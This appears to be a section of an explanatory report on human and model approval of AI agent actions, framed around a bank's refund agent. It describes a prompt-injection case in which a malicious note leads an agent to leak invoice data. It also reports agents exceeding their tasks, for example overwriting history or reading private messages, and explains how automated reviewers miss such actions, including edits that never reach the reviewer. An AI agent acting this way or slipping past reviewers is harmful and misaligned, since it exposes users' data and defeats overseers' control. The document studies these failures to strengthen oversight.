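*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did something similar with audits of medical records, and its results support separating autonomy from capability. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To meet a 76% reliability target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Sonnet 5 probably needed less review because its stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong. These review rates also depend on how well the reviewers do their job.

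### What triggers a request for approval

As with any other duty, somebody has to decide when human approval applies. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes several triggers for approval in current systems. The last column applies them to the bank.

| Trigger | Existing example | For the dispute agent |
|---|---|---|
| A rule covers the action | Claude Code's rules for what to allow, ask about or deny | Any refund above $500 |
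| The action would leave a restricted area | Codex asks before going outside its sandbox | A message to the hotel |
| A plan is ready | Devin, a programming agent, shows its plan and later the finished change | The proposed handling of a group booking |
| Several related actions are ready | IsolateGPT asks about them together | Ten refunds for the same fault at one hotel |

Fixed rules and human approval can work together. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate in which code first blocks whatever the rules forbid, then lets through whatever they allow, and sends the rest to a person. The designer sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests showing the approver whether an action is recoverable. It also raises the problem of what "deny"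 means when the agent can reach the same result another way. An employee who refuses a refund should therefore be able to stop the agent from issuing it by any route, not just reject one payment.

### What the approver sees

People who approve an agent's actions can judge only what the approval prompt shows them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative because it showed a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but whoever approves it authorises all the code inside the script.

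*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it helps approvers to have better information. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name all look fine, so the approver can detect the problem only by connecting the request with earlier steps. Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe.

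| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The user's instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Unsafe approvals were clearly less common when more information was given. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the estimated reduction in unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points, with an interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. For the dispute agent, a statement of the consequence might read "this is the second refund on this dispute, and together they come to $600".

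Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. Each person made only twelve decisions, and half of the requests were unsafe. An employee who handles hundreds of mostly correct refunds would probably be less alert.

### Approving without reading

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are presumably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they don't approve everything they see.

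The same article describes a more informative experiment. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose in a test environment than in their own code, and Anthropic had a product to promote. Still, the setting can't fully explain such a low refusal rate.

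The earlier break-even estimate for the bank's $500 limit assumed that an $8 review always catches a wrong refund. If 1.6% of refunds are wrong and the employee catches only 13.6% of those, the review pays for itself only on refunds above 8 / (0.016 × 0.136), or about $3,700. A real $8 review should catch more than a quick click does, but the bank has to find out whether its employees are actually doing that review.

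Many users eventually turn off approval prompts altogether. New users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. *Let the Agent Do It?* cautions that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, so the rise doesn't necessarily reflect growing trust.

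Setting rules in advance lets people decide once, with time to think, but in one study it blocked fewer overreaching actions than reviewing each action did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant that took 18 actions in a day, seven of which went beyond its task, such as reading private messages. One group reviewed every action individually and blocked 59.6% of the seven. Another group first wrote rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and blocked about 40%.

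The rules did so little because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which sent the actions back to them one at a time. They then approved 67% of the excessive actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group without rules. Writing a rule may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan didn't test this, and some of the rule-writing group joined later without random assignment. At least one of the excessive actions, a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, was also harmless. Participants reported high control under every design, so a bank can't rely on asking employees whether they feel in control.

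A recent failure can restore attention, but perhaps not for long. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had contained a visible failure. They resolved 1 of 11 when one correct task came between the failure and the defect. The samples are small, but the results give little reason to expect an employee to stay alert through weeks of correct refunds.

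### Handing routine approvals to a second model

AI companies have responded by having another model decide most approvals. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes OpenAI's version for Codex, in which a separate agent reviews actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. With it, sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than under manual approval. Anthropic's version, auto mode, is now the default in Claude Code on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

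Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the original version handled an action:

1. Code lets through actions on a safe list, such as reading files, and edits inside the project folder.
2. A model gives a quick yes-or-no answer on everything else, with instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If the answer is to block, the same model looks again and reasons at length.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way.
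5. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision, or tool results, where an attacker could have hidden instructions. The second review reduced wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary traffic.

The full process missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite its history. A dispute agent's reviewer could make the same mistake with a customer who says "just sort it out".

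In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. People who choose auto mode may do different work, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

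Outside tests have been less favourable. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode on tasks that did not make clear what the agent was allowed to do. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions across 128 scenarios, partly because the agent could do damage through file edits that were never sent to the reviewing model. Anthropic has strengthened the system since then.

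The reviewing model can also lack information about what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a command to clean up and rebuild a project that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that the command doesn't show. The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, reports the effects to a reviewing model, and restores the previous state if the model rejects them.

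On a test with harmful behaviour hidden inside ordinary tools, 62.7% of runs in auto mode ended in harm, compared with 6.9% when Caper replaced the built-in reviewer. Both used GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewing model, so the auto mode figure doesn't measure Anthropic's own reviewer. Without the report of effects, Caper's reviewer wrongly blocked 61.8% of matching harmless tasks, compared with 1% when it had the report, so making the reviewer stricter would not have been a substitute for giving it that information.

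Caper can't undo anything that leaves the isolated copy, so a bank couldn't try out a real payment this way. The bank could still compute the payment's effect on a copy of the account and show the result to the reviewer, whether a model or an employee.

Neither company presents its reviewer as a complete replacement for people. OpenAI's *Auto-review* states that the feature is not a deterministic guarantee and covers only actions for which the agent asks to cross a boundary. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. But referring difficult cases to a person works only if the person judges them well. In a third group in Yan's study, a model approved some actions itself and referred the rest to the user. It referred all seven excessive actions, and users approved them 46% of the time.

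### Showing people what the automation is doing

Overseers might do better with a continuous view of the agent's work than with occasional requests. Control room designers call this *transparency*, meaning that the display shows what the automation is responsible for, what it is doing and what effect it has. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) describes three experiments that tested it with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator.

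In the first two experiments, displays showed how the automation of individual components, such as controllers and protection systems, worked, and the results appeared to confirm that transparency improves human performance. In the third, the automation took over whole procedures and separate displays showed its activity, but the benefit did not recur. Skraaning and Jamieson recommend caution in extending the principle to more agent-like automation.

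The abstract doesn't give a reason, and the displays differed along with the automation. Perhaps an operator can relate a single controller to a single valve, whereas following a procedure means keeping up with a series of decisions made by something else. A message that a guard has refused a $600 refund resembles the first kind of display. A live feed of everything the dispute agent does resembles the second, so the bank shouldn't assume the feed will help its employees. The bank can test this by staging errors and counting how many the employees catch with and without the feed.

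### Who answers for a wrong refund

A customer disputes a $600 hotel charge. Code moves the case to the refund step, the model concludes that the hotel overcharged her, and an employee clicks "approve". The hotel later proves that the charge was correct.

Towards the customer and the hotel, the bank still answers for the mistake. Inside the bank, the answer depends on where the error arose. Canale separates an agent's proposal from the authority to act on it and the mechanism that puts it into effect, and a reasonable division of responsibility follows similar lines:

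| What went wrong | What the bank needs on record | Who answers inside the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Code opened the refund step before the hotel had replied | The state of the case and the version of the rule | Whoever approved the rule |
| The model misread the hotel's reply | The evidence it had, its conclusion and the rule it cited | Whoever let the model judge such claims and accepted its test results |
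| The employee overlooked a contradiction on her screen | What the screen showed and how long she had it open | The employee, if she had the time and information to notice |

A developer can investigate a step run by fixed code by replaying it. A model's decision is harder to investigate, because a rerun may produce a different judgement and the model's explanation may not reflect what caused the original one. This is a reason to test the model on many similar cases before giving it the duty, and to record who accepted the results.

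The employee had the last word, but if her screen showed only "Refund $600?" and this was her sixtieth request of the morning, she had no means of judging it properly. Blaming her for everything would also leave the people who designed the screen with no reason to improve it. But if approvers are never held responsible, they have even less reason to read the requests.

The bank can make the employee's share fairer by adding staged refunds with known errors to her queue, with payment disabled, and counting how many errors she and her colleagues catch. If attentive employees miss most of them, the bank should change the screen, send fewer requests or drop the approval step. A manager who sees those results and keeps the step unchanged should answer for the errors that get through.
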